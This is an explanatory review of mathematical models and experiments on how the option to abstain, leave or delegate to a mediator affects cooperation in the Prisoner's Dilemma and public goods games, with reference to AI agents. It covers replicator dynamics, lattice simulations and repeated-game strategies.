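# How the option to abstain, leave or call in a third party affects cooperation among AI agents

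## The games, and four ways of not taking part

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied such situations since the 1950s, mostly through small games with numerical payoffs, and in most of those games players cannot opt out. Outside the games, taking part is often optional, as when a firm can turn down a deal or a country can stay out of a treaty. AI agents, which are programs that act for a user with some freedom over how they do it, often have the same choice when they trade or share resources with one another. Having this choice might make cooperation more stable, but it might also let agents free-ride, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. Much depends on what an agent may decline and what it gives up by declining.

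### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game

The best-known social dilemma has two players. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for AI agents, use a version in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row:

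| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T (temptation) is 3, R (reward) is 2, P (punishment) is 1 and S (the sucker's payoff) is 0. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone.

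The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of G players holds one token and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than G, and shares the result equally. *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (2021) gives player i's payoff as

$$u_i = \frac{r}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} a_j + (1 - a_i)$$

where a is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who keeps the token. A contributed token brings its owner only r/G, which is less than one token, so keeping it always pays. But it brings the group r, which is more than one. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, there are three players and r is 1.5. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5. If nobody does, each ends with 1. A lone free-rider gets 2 and leaves the two contributors with 1 each.

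Some papers leave the kept token out of the count, which matters when comparing payoffs across papers. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) does this, so every payoff in its model is 1 lower than the formula gives.

### Adding the choice to abstain

Hauert and colleagues credit Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, with an observation that seems obvious once somebody has made it: most analyses of the Prisoner's Dilemma took over from the story the fact that the players are prisoners. The Optional Prisoner's Dilemma drops it. Players get a third move, abstaining, which gives both of them a fixed payoff, σ (sigma), whatever the other does. A player whose strategy is always to abstain is a loner, and σ is the loner's payoff. It lies between P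 and R, so that sitting out beats mutual defection and loses to mutual cooperation. With σ at 1.5 the full game is:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Abstain** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Abstaining against a defector yields 1.5 and defecting yields only 1, so defection is no longer the best reply to every move, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual abstention is now an equilibrium, but only a weak one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because once one player abstains, the other gets 1.5 whatever it does.

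Let q be the chance that a partner who plays will cooperate. Cooperating then pays 2q on average and defecting pays 1 + 2q, while staying out pays 1.5. A player set on cooperating should therefore enter only if q is above three quarters, but a player set on defecting should enter if q is above one quarter. On this calculation, the option to abstain deters cooperators more readily than defectors. Orbell and Dawes describe an opposing effect. If intending cooperators are more willing to play, they meet each other more often and earn more per encounter. In their laboratory data intending cooperators were indeed more willing to play, although they had no special ability to recognise defectors. The calculation leaves out this effect because it gives everyone the same q, whereas people tend to guess at others' behaviour from their own.

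### Four options that are easy to confuse

The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, use "exit" to mean abstaining from a single game for a payoff σ. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses "opting out" to mean changing opponent, with a payoff for that round lower than that of mutual defection. Results about abstaining from a single game do not carry over to changing opponent, or the reverse.

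An agent that abstains sits out one round and can play again in the next. Two agents might, for example, lend each other idle processor time overnight. An agent that abstains runs its user's job on its own machine that night. It gives up the gain from mutual lending and any chance to exploit the other agent, and it receives the payoff σ whatever the other agent does.

Leaving means ending a repeated interaction with one partner, usually to be matched with another. An agent that buys market data for its user might receive stale figures twice and ask the marketplace for a different supplier. It gives up its future with the old partner, including any cooperation that may have taken many rounds to build, and perhaps some income while it searches. The new partner will be a stranger, so the value of leaving depends on who else is looking for a partner. If most of them are agents that others have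 already left, leaving may be worth very little. In a group, one departure can also end the arrangement for the rest. In the model of *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, a group dissolves as soon as any member leaves, and all its members go back to the matching pool. In some other models, an agent that leaves lives alone instead of getting a new partner. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to leave makes cooperation more likely if the payoff from living alone is neither too high nor too low.

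Staying out means declining an agreement or institution that others join. Suppose the agents on a shared computing cluster can sign a pact to run their large jobs at night, which shortens the daytime queue. An agent that does not sign gives up its say over the terms. Whether it gives up anything more depends on whether the benefit is excludable, meaning that the members can withhold it from outsiders. National defence is the standard example of a non-excludable good in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, because one person could not prevent another from benefiting. The shorter queue is non-excludable if the cluster serves all agents alike, but excludable if the operator reserves a fast queue for agents that signed.

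In the three-player public goods game, the payoff from staying out depends on whether the benefit is excludable. Two players sign and contribute, the third stays out and keeps its token, and the pool grows to 3. If the benefit is non-excludable, the pool splits three ways and the outsider ends with 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. If the benefit is excludable, the two members take 1.5 each and the outsider has only its own token. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) describes the non-excludable case as a trade-off for the outsider, which keeps what it owns and benefits from what the others provide but can no longer affect how much they provide. Agents can also stay out of contracts, which set payments between players based on how each one acts.

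An agent that hands the decision or the dispute to a third party stays in the game but gives up control. A mediator plays for the agents that delegate to it, following a rule published in advance. For example, two trading agents could let an exchange carry out their swap under a rule that completes it only if both have delegated. Neither can then back out after the other has paid, and each still receives the payoff from the mediator's play. An arbitrator makes a binding ruling after a dispute has arisen. If a seller of computing time delivers half the promised hours, the buyer and seller might agree to let the marketplace decide on a refund. They give up the right to settle the matter themselves and must accept the ruling even if it goes against them.

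### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers can compare the same game with and without each option, in a model or an experiment, to measure how the option changes the rate of cooperation, the total payoff and the share of free-riders.

The baseline here is compulsory play, and that choice affects the answer. In one version of the model by Hauert and colleagues, cooperators, defectors and loners keep replacing one another in a cycle, and the average payoff over time is exactly σ, the same as if the game had never existed. This is still much better than the result of the compulsory game, where everyone ends up defecting and gets nothing from the public good.

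The three measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same option. For example, a population might play the Prisoner's Dilemma above in random pairs, with a fifth of the players cooperating. Each act of cooperation uses up 1 and produces 2, so the average payoff is 1.2. If the players can then abstain for a payoff σ of 1.5, and all of them do, cooperation falls from 20 per cent to zero, and the option is a failure by that measure. It is a success by the other two, because free-riding falls from 80 per cent to zero and the average payoff rises to 1.5. If σ were 1.1, the same change in behaviour would lower the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.1.

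The rate of cooperation depends on whether abstainers are counted. If 30 agents in a hundred cooperate, 10 defect and 60 abstain, the rate is 30 per cent of all agents but 75 per cent of those who play. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018), which simulates agents that each abstain with some probability, uses the stricter measure and counts a cooperator only for the share of games it plays. An outsider that enjoys a non-excludable benefit is a free-rider, even if it never made a promise it could break, but an abstainer that receives only σ is not, because it takes nothing from anybody.

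Measures that increase cooperation can also lower the total payoff. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares players who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors with players who do so to reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward usually produced the higher total payoff, which makes sense, since punishment reduces the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished player. The paper also models an institution that can take three units from a defector for each unit it spends. Total payoff was highest when about 80 per cent of players cooperated, and harsher penalties reduced it.

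Song and Han found a similar split in a game with abstention, where players can first promise to cooperate and an institution then pays a reward. A strict rule that pays only those who promise and cooperate gets more cooperation than a flexible rule that also pays those who promise and then abstain. But the flexible rule can give the higher total payoff when σ is large and the reward budget is small, because abstaining is then a decent outcome and the strict rule discourages it. Many published results cannot be checked for this kind of conflict because, according to *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), existing models of outside interventions largely overlook total payoff.

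### What each kind of study can show

Most of the mathematical work uses replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. A strategy's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the strategy's payoff and the average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, when cooperators and defectors are equally common, cooperators earn 1 and defectors earn 2. The average is 1.5, so the cooperators' share shrinks. Players in such a model don't plan ahead; they copy success. Researchers can use the method to work out exactly what follows from a set of assumptions over whole ranges of payoffs, but changing an assumption that looks minor can completely change the conclusions. For example, Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, found that players who meet at random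 all end up abstaining, while some cooperation survives among players on a grid who meet only their four neighbours.

In *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, Nosenzo and Tufano used a one-shot public goods game with people to separate two explanations for why voluntary participation can raise contributions. It raised them only through the threat of not taking part. The selection of like-minded partners, which Orbell and Dawes stress, seemed to play a minor role. The experiment doesn't show whether software agents respond to the same threat.

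In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought high rewards. When several such programs learn together, each one's best action shifts as the others change. These simulations can produce strategies that no modeller specified in advance. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work finding that independent learners tend to end up defecting in social dilemmas played once. They also note that researchers must build a learning agent for one particular set of rules, which limits comparisons because it is hard to say what "the same agent" would be under different rules.

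A language-model agent avoids that difficulty because it can read the rules of any game in plain words and answer with a move. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. Tewolde and colleagues instructed six models released in 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points. Without any added mechanism, five of them defected almost every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games.

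Tewolde and colleagues proved that repeated play with one partner and a detailed public record of past conduct can each sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. In their experiments, however, the models achieved only 59 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation under repeated play and 23 per cent with the public record. These figures are averages over four games, with only three runs of each pairing, and they describe particular models under particular instructions. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers suspect this may be because the game appears so often in the models' training text. An unfamiliar game may be a better guide to how such agents would behave in a real market.

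## Mathematical models of a single game that players may sit out

In the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is never better than defecting, whatever the other player does, so a rational player can rule out cooperating. Abstaining is better than defecting against a defector, so two rational players both abstain. The option to abstain therefore raises each player's payoff from P, the payoff for mutual defection, to σ, the payoff for abstaining. With σ at 1.5, each player gets 1.5 instead of the 1 they would get if they had to play, but this is still less than the 2 each would get from mutual cooperation.

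Players who copy successful strategies instead of reasoning also end up abstaining, provided they meet in random pairs. In Szabó and Hauert's account, defectors take over a population of cooperators, and loners take over a population of defectors. Cooperators can then begin to spread among the loners if there are at least two of them to meet each other, but defectors do even better, and the population returns to abstaining. Cooperation lasts longer only if the model adds something, such as larger groups, fixed neighbours or repeated play.

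### Groups that shrink when players abstain

Hauert and colleagues model larger groups by repeatedly drawing N players at random from a large population and offering them a public goods game. Loners decline and receive a payoff σ. Among the remaining k players, each cooperator contributes 1 to a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared among those k players. If only one player is willing to take part, that player also receives σ. Each player earns 0 in a group of defectors and r − 1 in a group of cooperators, and σ lies between these two payoffs. Players choose their strategies before the draw. They need no memory, and they don't need to identify defectors, which they would have to do to punish them.

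Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners in the population. The average payoffs are then

$$P_l = \sigma$$

$$P_d = \sigma z^{N-1} + r\,\frac{x}{1-z}\left(1 - \frac{1-z^N}{N(1-z)}\right)$$

$$P_c = P_d - F(z), \qquad F(z) = 1 + (r-1)z^{N-1} - \frac{r}{N}\cdot\frac{1-z^N}{1-z}$$

The first term of the defector's payoff covers the case in which none of the other N − 1 players wants to take part. In the second term, x/(1 − z) is the share of cooperators among willing players, and the large bracket is the average fraction of a group that a player's partners make up. F(z) is the defectors' average payoff advantage over cooperators, which *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) derives in full. A cooperator in a group of k contributes 1 and gets r/k of it back, and F is this net loss averaged over all possible group sizes. F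 depends on how many players abstain, but not on σ or on how many of the participants cooperate.

With N = 5 and r = 3, a player who is willing to take part faces the following odds when 46 per cent of the population are loners:

| Participants | Return on one's own contribution of 1 | Net gain from contributing | Chance of this group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | – | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 21% |
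| 3 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 8% |

Contributing raises a player's own payoff in a pair, makes no difference to it in a group of three and lowers it in a larger group. If nobody abstains, every group has five members and defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators. When 46.1 per cent of players abstain, the gains from contributing in pairs offset the losses in groups of four and five. Above that share, cooperators earn more than defectors on average, and at 80 per cent they earn about 0.2 more.

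Cooperators can earn more than defectors on average, even though a defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator within any one group. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten and r = 5. One has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Across both groups, the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average defector 1.6, because most of the cooperators are in the group with higher payoffs and most of the defectors are in the other.

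The example assumes two lopsided groups. In the model, such groups have to arise by chance, which happens often when groups are small. If players are paired at random with r = 3 and half of them cooperate, a cooperator earns 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector, or 1.25 on average. A defector earns 1.5 with a cooperator and 0 with another defector, or 0.75 on average. Defectors earn more than their partners in every mixed pair but less than cooperators on average, because a defector can never be in a pair of two cooperators.

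### The cycle, and when it fails

Loners spread when the fraction of participants who cooperate is below σ/(r − 1), and decline when it is above. This threshold is one half if r = 3 and σ = 1. With these values, when nearly everybody takes part and cooperates, groups are large, so defectors out-earn cooperators and spread. Once defectors make up more than half of the participants, taking part yields less than σ on average, and loners spread. Once loners pass 46 per cent of the population, groups are small enough for cooperators to out-earn defectors, and the cooperators' share of the remaining participants rises. When that share passes one half, taking part again yields more than σ on average. Loners then decline, groups grow, and defectors out-earn cooperators again. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, reports that Semmann and colleagues confirmed such oscillations experimentally.

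Abstention can produce cooperation without punishment because it suspends the social dilemma from time to time. During those periods cooperators out-earn defectors, so contributing is in their own interest on average, and no player learns to contribute at a loss. This requires a pool that participants divide among themselves, so that each gets more when fewer take part. A shared weather forecast, by contrast, is worth the same to each user however many others read it, so contributing to it would become no more attractive if some users stopped taking part.

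The smallest group that can play has two members, and a contributor in a pair gets back r/2. If r is 2 or less, then, no group is ever small enough for contributing to pay. With N = 2 the defectors' lead simplifies to

$$F(z) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)(1-z)$$

which is positive for every r below 2 as long as anybody takes part. Loners cannot make a pair smaller without cancelling the game, which is why pairs always end in abstention. The same thing happens in larger groups if r is at most 2. Brief bursts of cooperation interrupt long periods in which almost everyone abstains, and the population always returns to abstaining.

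Above r = 2, the population cycles endlessly around a resting point at which all three strategies earn the same. The size of the swings stays constant and depends only on where the population started. Hauert and colleagues call this behaviour highly degenerate, meaning that it depends on special features which most models of this kind lack. If players sometimes switch to whichever strategy is currently best, the swings fade and all three strategies coexist at steady shares. In a simulation of 5,000 players who copy anyone doing better than themselves, the swings continue. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) studies a three-way cycle in which the swings grow more extreme and each strategy dominates for longer every time round. In a finite population, such a swing can wipe out one of the strategies and stop the cycle. The best-supported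 claim is therefore that abstention breaks the deadlock of mutual defection. How steady the resulting cooperation is depends on how players revise their strategies.

### What the option is worth in the long run

The cycling population earns an average of exactly σ over time. Each strategy grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. Since each strategy returns to its starting share after a full cycle, it must have earned exactly the population average over that cycle. Loners always earn σ, so cooperators and defectors also average σ. With r = 3 and σ = 1, full cooperation would give each player an average of 2, whereas the cycling population averages 1.

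More surprisingly, a more productive public good does not help. Among those who take part, the long-run share of cooperators is σ/(r − 1), which falls as r rises. The formulas give these shares at the resting point, rounded to whole per cents:

| N | r | σ | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 1 |
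| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 40% | 13% | 46% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 6% | 6% | 89% | 1 |

Raising r from 3 to 4 draws loners into the game, but nearly all of the additional participants are defectors. Raising the loner's payoff by half has the opposite effect and turns half of the defectors into cooperators. Larger groups make everyone less willing to play, because many more players have to abstain before groups become small enough.

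Such results are common when three strategies beat one another in a cycle. According to *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* (2026), weakening one competitor in a cycle often hurts its predator most. Here the reverse seems to happen, and strengthening a strategy helps its predator. A higher r makes cooperators stronger against loners, which benefits defectors because they exploit cooperators. A higher σ makes loners stronger against defectors, which benefits cooperators because they replace loners. Hauert and colleagues conclude that the way to get more cooperation in this model is to raise the loner's payoff or reduce the group size. However, σ has to stay below r − 1, because above that even a group of cooperators earns less than a loner.

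### Players with fixed neighbours

Agents that always deal with the same few partners resemble players on a grid more than players drawn at random. On a grid, cooperators can survive without the option to abstain, because they form clusters and mostly benefit one another. Loners widen the range of r in which cooperators survive. Hauert and colleagues put players on a square lattice, where each belongs to groups of nine, and set σ to 1. In the compulsory game, cooperators survived only if r was above about 3.90. When players could abstain, cooperators survived whenever r was above σ + 1, which is 2. Above about 4.17, loners died out because cooperators no longer needed them.

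*Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) gives two reasons why loners help. They take up places along the edge of a cluster of cooperators that defectors would otherwise occupy, and they reduce the number of participants, which weakens the dilemma as it does in random groups. Clusters of cooperators expand into loners' territory on one side while defectors invade them on the other, and waves of the three strategies travel across the grid. Other lattice studies measure the effect, including Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, which uses groups of five and a copying rule under which players sometimes adopt a worse strategy.

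| Study and group size | σ | Lowest r for cooperation, compulsory | Lowest r with abstention | Loners die out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauert and colleagues, 9 | 1 | 3.90 | 2 | 4.17 |
| Szabó and Hauert, 5 | 1 | 4.53 | 2 | 4.60 |
| Hauert and Szabó, 9 | 0.8 | 3.27 | 2.03 | 3.70 |
| Hauert and Szabó, 5 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| Hauert and Szabó, 2 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.80 | 1.87 |

The compulsory threshold for groups of five is 4.53 in one study and 2.40 in the other, largely because the copying rules differ, so we can infer little about any real system from the exact figures. The direction of the effect is the same in every row except the last. With a loner's payoff of 0.8, two cooperators do no better than loners until r reaches 1.8, at which point cooperators can already survive without the option to abstain. Hauert and Szabó note that abstention can help pairs too, but only if the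 loner's payoff is smaller.

The lattice model also reproduces the odd effect of making the public good more productive. In Szabó and Hauert's simulations with groups of five, defectors became more common as r rose and almost vanished as it fell towards 2. The share of cooperators stayed within a narrow range as long as all three strategies coexisted.

On a lattice, the average payoff need not equal σ, because players compare themselves only with their neighbours. It can fall below σ, as Hauert and colleagues observed at low r and Hauert and Szabó observed for pairs while all three strategies coexisted. In these cases the population would be better off without the game. In the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice, by contrast, Szabó and Hauert found an average payoff above σ.

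The size of σ relative to the reward for mutual cooperation probably explains much of the difference. Where the average fell below σ, loners earned nearly as much as cooperators in a group where everyone cooperated. In the pairs, for instance, two cooperators at r = 1.82 earn 0.82 each and a loner earns 0.8, so players who take part risk exploitation for a gain of 0.02. In the simulations by Szabó and Hauert, σ was only 0.3 and mutual cooperators earned 1 each. Exploitation also did little harm in that game, because a cooperator who met a defector got 0, no less than each player got when both defected.

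The results of those simulations also depended heavily on the pattern of connections. Szabó and Hauert compared a square lattice with a random network in which every player also had four neighbours. On the lattice, loners disappeared when the temptation T was below about 1.03. Above that, all three strategies coexisted at steady levels, and a higher temptation led to more loners and fewer defectors. On the random network, where clusters form less easily, the strategies' shares began to oscillate once T passed about 1.49. At still higher temptations, the oscillations grew until a strategy died out. With T at 1.8 and a million players, about 87 per cent of runs ended with loners only and 13 per cent with defectors only.

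All of these players copy others, but an agent may instead learn from its own rewards, as in Q-learning, where it keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) places such learners on a lattice and finds that cooperation appears in the compulsory game once r passes about 3.29. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that when these learners can also abstain, loners again hold back the spread of defectors, but cooperation does not simply rise or fall as the parameters change.

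### Occasional abstention and links that weaken

Loners in these models always abstain, whoever their partner is, which few real agents would do. Cardinot and colleagues gave each player on a 102 by 102 lattice its own probability of abstaining, in nine steps from 0 to 1, and a fixed disposition to cooperate or defect. Players copied both traits from successful neighbours. This produced more cooperation than either compulsory play or a population in which each player either always played or always abstained. Players who always abstained died out in most settings.

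This happens because cooperators on a grid need a few rounds to form clusters, and defectors spread fastest before then. Cooperators who occasionally abstain meet fewer defectors early on. Later, abstaining holds them back because they miss rounds with other cooperators. These occasional abstainers usually survived alongside defectors, and took over only when the temptation to defect was fairly small and all players updated their strategies at the same time.

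Cardinot, O'Riordan and Griffith (2017), in *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation*, let players change how much each neighbour matters to them. Every link starts with a weight of 1, and the payoff from that neighbour counts in proportion to the weight. A link gains weight if it brings the player more than that player's average link, and loses weight if it brings less. With temptation at 1.9, close to its maximum, and σ at 0.6, defectors took over when links were adjustable but players could not abstain, and abstainers took over when players could abstain but links were fixed. Combining adjustable links with abstention produced high levels of cooperation. When a single step could take a weight from 1 to either of its limits, 0.2 or 1.8, abstainers first eliminated the defectors, and the few surviving clusters of cooperators then took over from the abstainers.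 With smaller steps, the three strategies kept displacing one another. Where adjustable links already kept cooperation stable without abstainers, adding abstainers changed nothing.

So abstention seems to be good at removing defectors and poor at rewarding cooperators. In this model the links do the second job.

### Small populations and absence by accident

In a small population, a strategy can come to dominate by chance even if it earns slightly less than its rivals. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, studied games between pairs in such populations, where players occasionally switch to a random strategy. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. They also varied the number of loner strategies, n, all with identical payoffs, so that random switches lead to abstention n times as often.

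When payoffs have only a weak influence on who copies whom, and every player can meet every other, cooperators outnumber defectors in a large population if

$$\frac{c}{b} < \frac{n}{n+4}$$

With one way to abstain, b must be more than five times c; with two, more than three times c; and with four, more than twice c. Without loners the condition can never hold. The loner's payoff doesn't appear in the condition because, under weak selection, the loners' share depends almost entirely on random switching. This does not contradict the finding that random pairs always end up abstaining, because that finding assumes an infinite population and no random switching. Even when the condition holds with one type of loner, each of the three strategies makes up about a third of the population, and cooperators are only slightly ahead of defectors.

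Jeong and colleagues also asked whether abstention and fixed neighbours reinforce each other. They arranged players in a ring, where neighbours compete to replace a player who dies. The ring alone favours cooperators if c is less than half of b, and abstention alone does so if c is less than a fifth of b. Together they raise the limit to 7/11 of b, slightly less than the sum of the two separate limits. When payoffs strongly influence copying, some games favour cooperators in a mixed population but defectors on the ring, so two arrangements that each help cooperation can evidently interfere with each other.

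In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, Ginsberg and Fu (2017) removed the choice of whether to play. Everyone agrees to take part, but each player has a fixed probability of being unable to turn up, as when a flooded road stops a hunter from joining the hunting party. The more often players are absent, the lower the r that cooperators need. In a large population the condition is the same as in the model by Hauert and colleagues, so in groups of five with r = 3, cooperators again gain the advantage over defectors when players are absent 46 per cent of the time. The benefit evidently comes from smaller groups and would arise even if nobody meant to avoid defectors.

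The results change when the probability of absence can evolve. In a two-player version, Ginsberg and Fu found that small mutations push the population towards complete defection and complete absence, after which cooperators may reappear by chance. Imposing random absences on a group of agents might therefore produce more cooperation than letting them choose when to be absent, although no one seems to have tested this.

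### Whether abstaining protects the other player

In the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's decision to abstain gives both players σ. This is a generous assumption. If an agent withdraws from a joint job after its partner has reserved computing time, the partner may have nothing to fall back on. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, analysed a game in which the safe move protects only the player who makes it. The example is a person who moves away from an area at risk from climate change, which solves that person's problem and nobody else's. With mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0, the row player's payoffs are:

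| | Cooperate | Defect | Individual solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | S | S |
| **Defect** | T | 0 | 0 |
| **Individual solution** | σ | σ | σ |

In the usual game, a cooperator who meets a loner gets σ, so it loses nothing by trying to cooperate. In Takesue's game it gets S, which is negative and is the same payoff it would get from meeting a defector. A population in which everyone takes the individual solution is therefore stable, and it is the only stable outcome when players meet at random.

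On a lattice, some cooperation survived through the familiar cycle. In one set of simulations with the costs and benefits of the original example, cooperation never exceeded 23 per cent. Other payoffs allowed full cooperation, but only while players copied without error. When Takesue let players switch to a random strategy with a probability as low as one in a hundred million, cooperation fell sharply and in many cases disappeared. The random switches put defectors inside clusters of cooperators, and players with the individual solution then displaced the defectors. With these rare switches, the individual solution dominated the population once it was worth about half as much as mutual cooperation.

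Promises don't solve the problem of abstention in two-player games either. Song and Han modelled 100 players who could first accept a non-binding commitment, with a small payoff deduction if both players in a pair accepted, and could still cooperate, defect or abstain afterwards. Players were slightly more willing to accept than in the compulsory game, but any deduction reduced cooperation almost to zero, and abstention rose with σ.

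Rewards for keeping the commitment changed the outcome, and the effect of a higher σ depended on the rule for giving them. Under the strict rule, which rewards only cooperation, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators, in a game where mutual cooperation earns 1. Raising σ then drove out players who accepted the commitment and defected. Under the flexible rule, raising σ led to more players who promised, abstained and collected the reward, and fewer who cooperated. Unlike ordinary loners, these abstainers take something from others, since somebody has to fund the reward.

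## Mathematical models of repeated games in which players may sit out or leave

Players who meet repeatedly, unlike those who meet only once, can respond to what their partner does. The threat of a response often keeps them cooperating, because a player that defects now may face defection later. If players can also stay away, a cooperator can do so in response to a defection, but a defector can do so to avoid the response. The outcome depends largely on whether a player that stays away later returns to the same partners or moves on to strangers.

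### Abstaining for a round and coming back

*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studies groups that repeatedly play a public goods game in which players can abstain and later rejoin the same group. In the main simulations, groups have three members, contributions are multiplied by r = 1.4, and the payoff for abstaining is σ = 0.1. Relative to keeping its token, each player earns 0.4 if all cooperate, 0.1 if all abstain and 0 if all defect. Because r is below 2, a player earns less in a single round by cooperating than by defecting, even if abstention shrinks the group to two.

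Players choose their moves based on how many group members cooperated and defected in the previous round. Three players can produce ten such outcomes, and a strategy assigns one of three moves to each, which gives 3¹⁰ or 59,049 strategies. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 players who copied successful strategies, occasionally switched to a random one, and made the wrong move by accident 1 per cent of the time. Everyone defected at the start, but the cooperation rate reached 93.9 per cent. The repeated game without abstention produced little cooperation, and the rate stayed below 40 per cent when the game with abstention was played only once.

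Two classes of strategies, which Chen and colleagues call OD-TFT and DO-OFT, held the population for about 90 per cent of the time. The O stands for opting out, their term for abstaining. These are the moves that matter most:

| Previous round | OD-TFT | DO-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Two cooperated, one defected | Defect | Abstain |
| All three defected | Abstain | Cooperate |
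| All three abstained | Cooperate | Defect |

In a group of OD-TFT players, one defection leads to a round in which all defect, then a round in which all abstain, and then cooperation again. A group of DO-OFT players abstains first, then defects, then cooperates. Both groups punish a defection for two rounds and recover from an accidental one in the third.

The second round of punishment makes defecting against OD-TFT less profitable than cooperating. A player that defects while the other two cooperate earns 0.93 in that round instead of 0.4. In the compulsory game, the standard comparison is a strategy called all-or-none, which cooperates if everybody made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise, so it punishes for one round. The defector earns 0.93 over two rounds, more than the 0.8 it would have earned by cooperating. Against OD-TFT, it earns 0.93, then 0, then 0.1, a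 total of 1.03 over three rounds, which is less than the 1.2 it would have earned by cooperating.

For a group of n players, the same comparison gives the condition under which OD-TFT is a Nash equilibrium:

$$3(r-1) \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,r + \sigma$$

The left side is the payoff from three rounds of cooperation, and the right side is the payoff from defecting once and then being punished. If σ is close to zero, r must be at least 3n/(2n + 1), which is 1.29 for three players. All-or-none requires an r of at least 2n/(n + 1), or 1.5. The simulations used an r between these two thresholds, where only the strategies with abstention can sustain cooperation.

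Players in the compulsory game cannot punish a defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again, because they remember only one round. After a round of mutual defection, they cannot tell whether they have just begun the punishment or just finished it, so they must either forgive at once or defect for good. Defecting for good is a stronger threat, but a single accident then ends cooperation permanently. Players who can abstain can keep track of the punishment, because a round in which everyone abstains looks different from one in which everyone defects. Chen and colleagues point out that strategies with a two-round memory achieve the same thing without abstention, and that adding two more ways of abstaining raised cooperation further. Agents that keep a full log of past rounds may therefore gain much less from the option to abstain than these players do.

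Raising the loner's payoff σ has the opposite effect from the single game, where it turned defectors into cooperators. In the repeated game, a defector collects σ while being punished, so a higher σ makes the punishment milder. At r = 1.4, OD-TFT stops being an equilibrium once σ exceeds 0.27. In the simulations, a small σ was enough for high cooperation, and a large σ reduced cooperation because players settled for the safe income.

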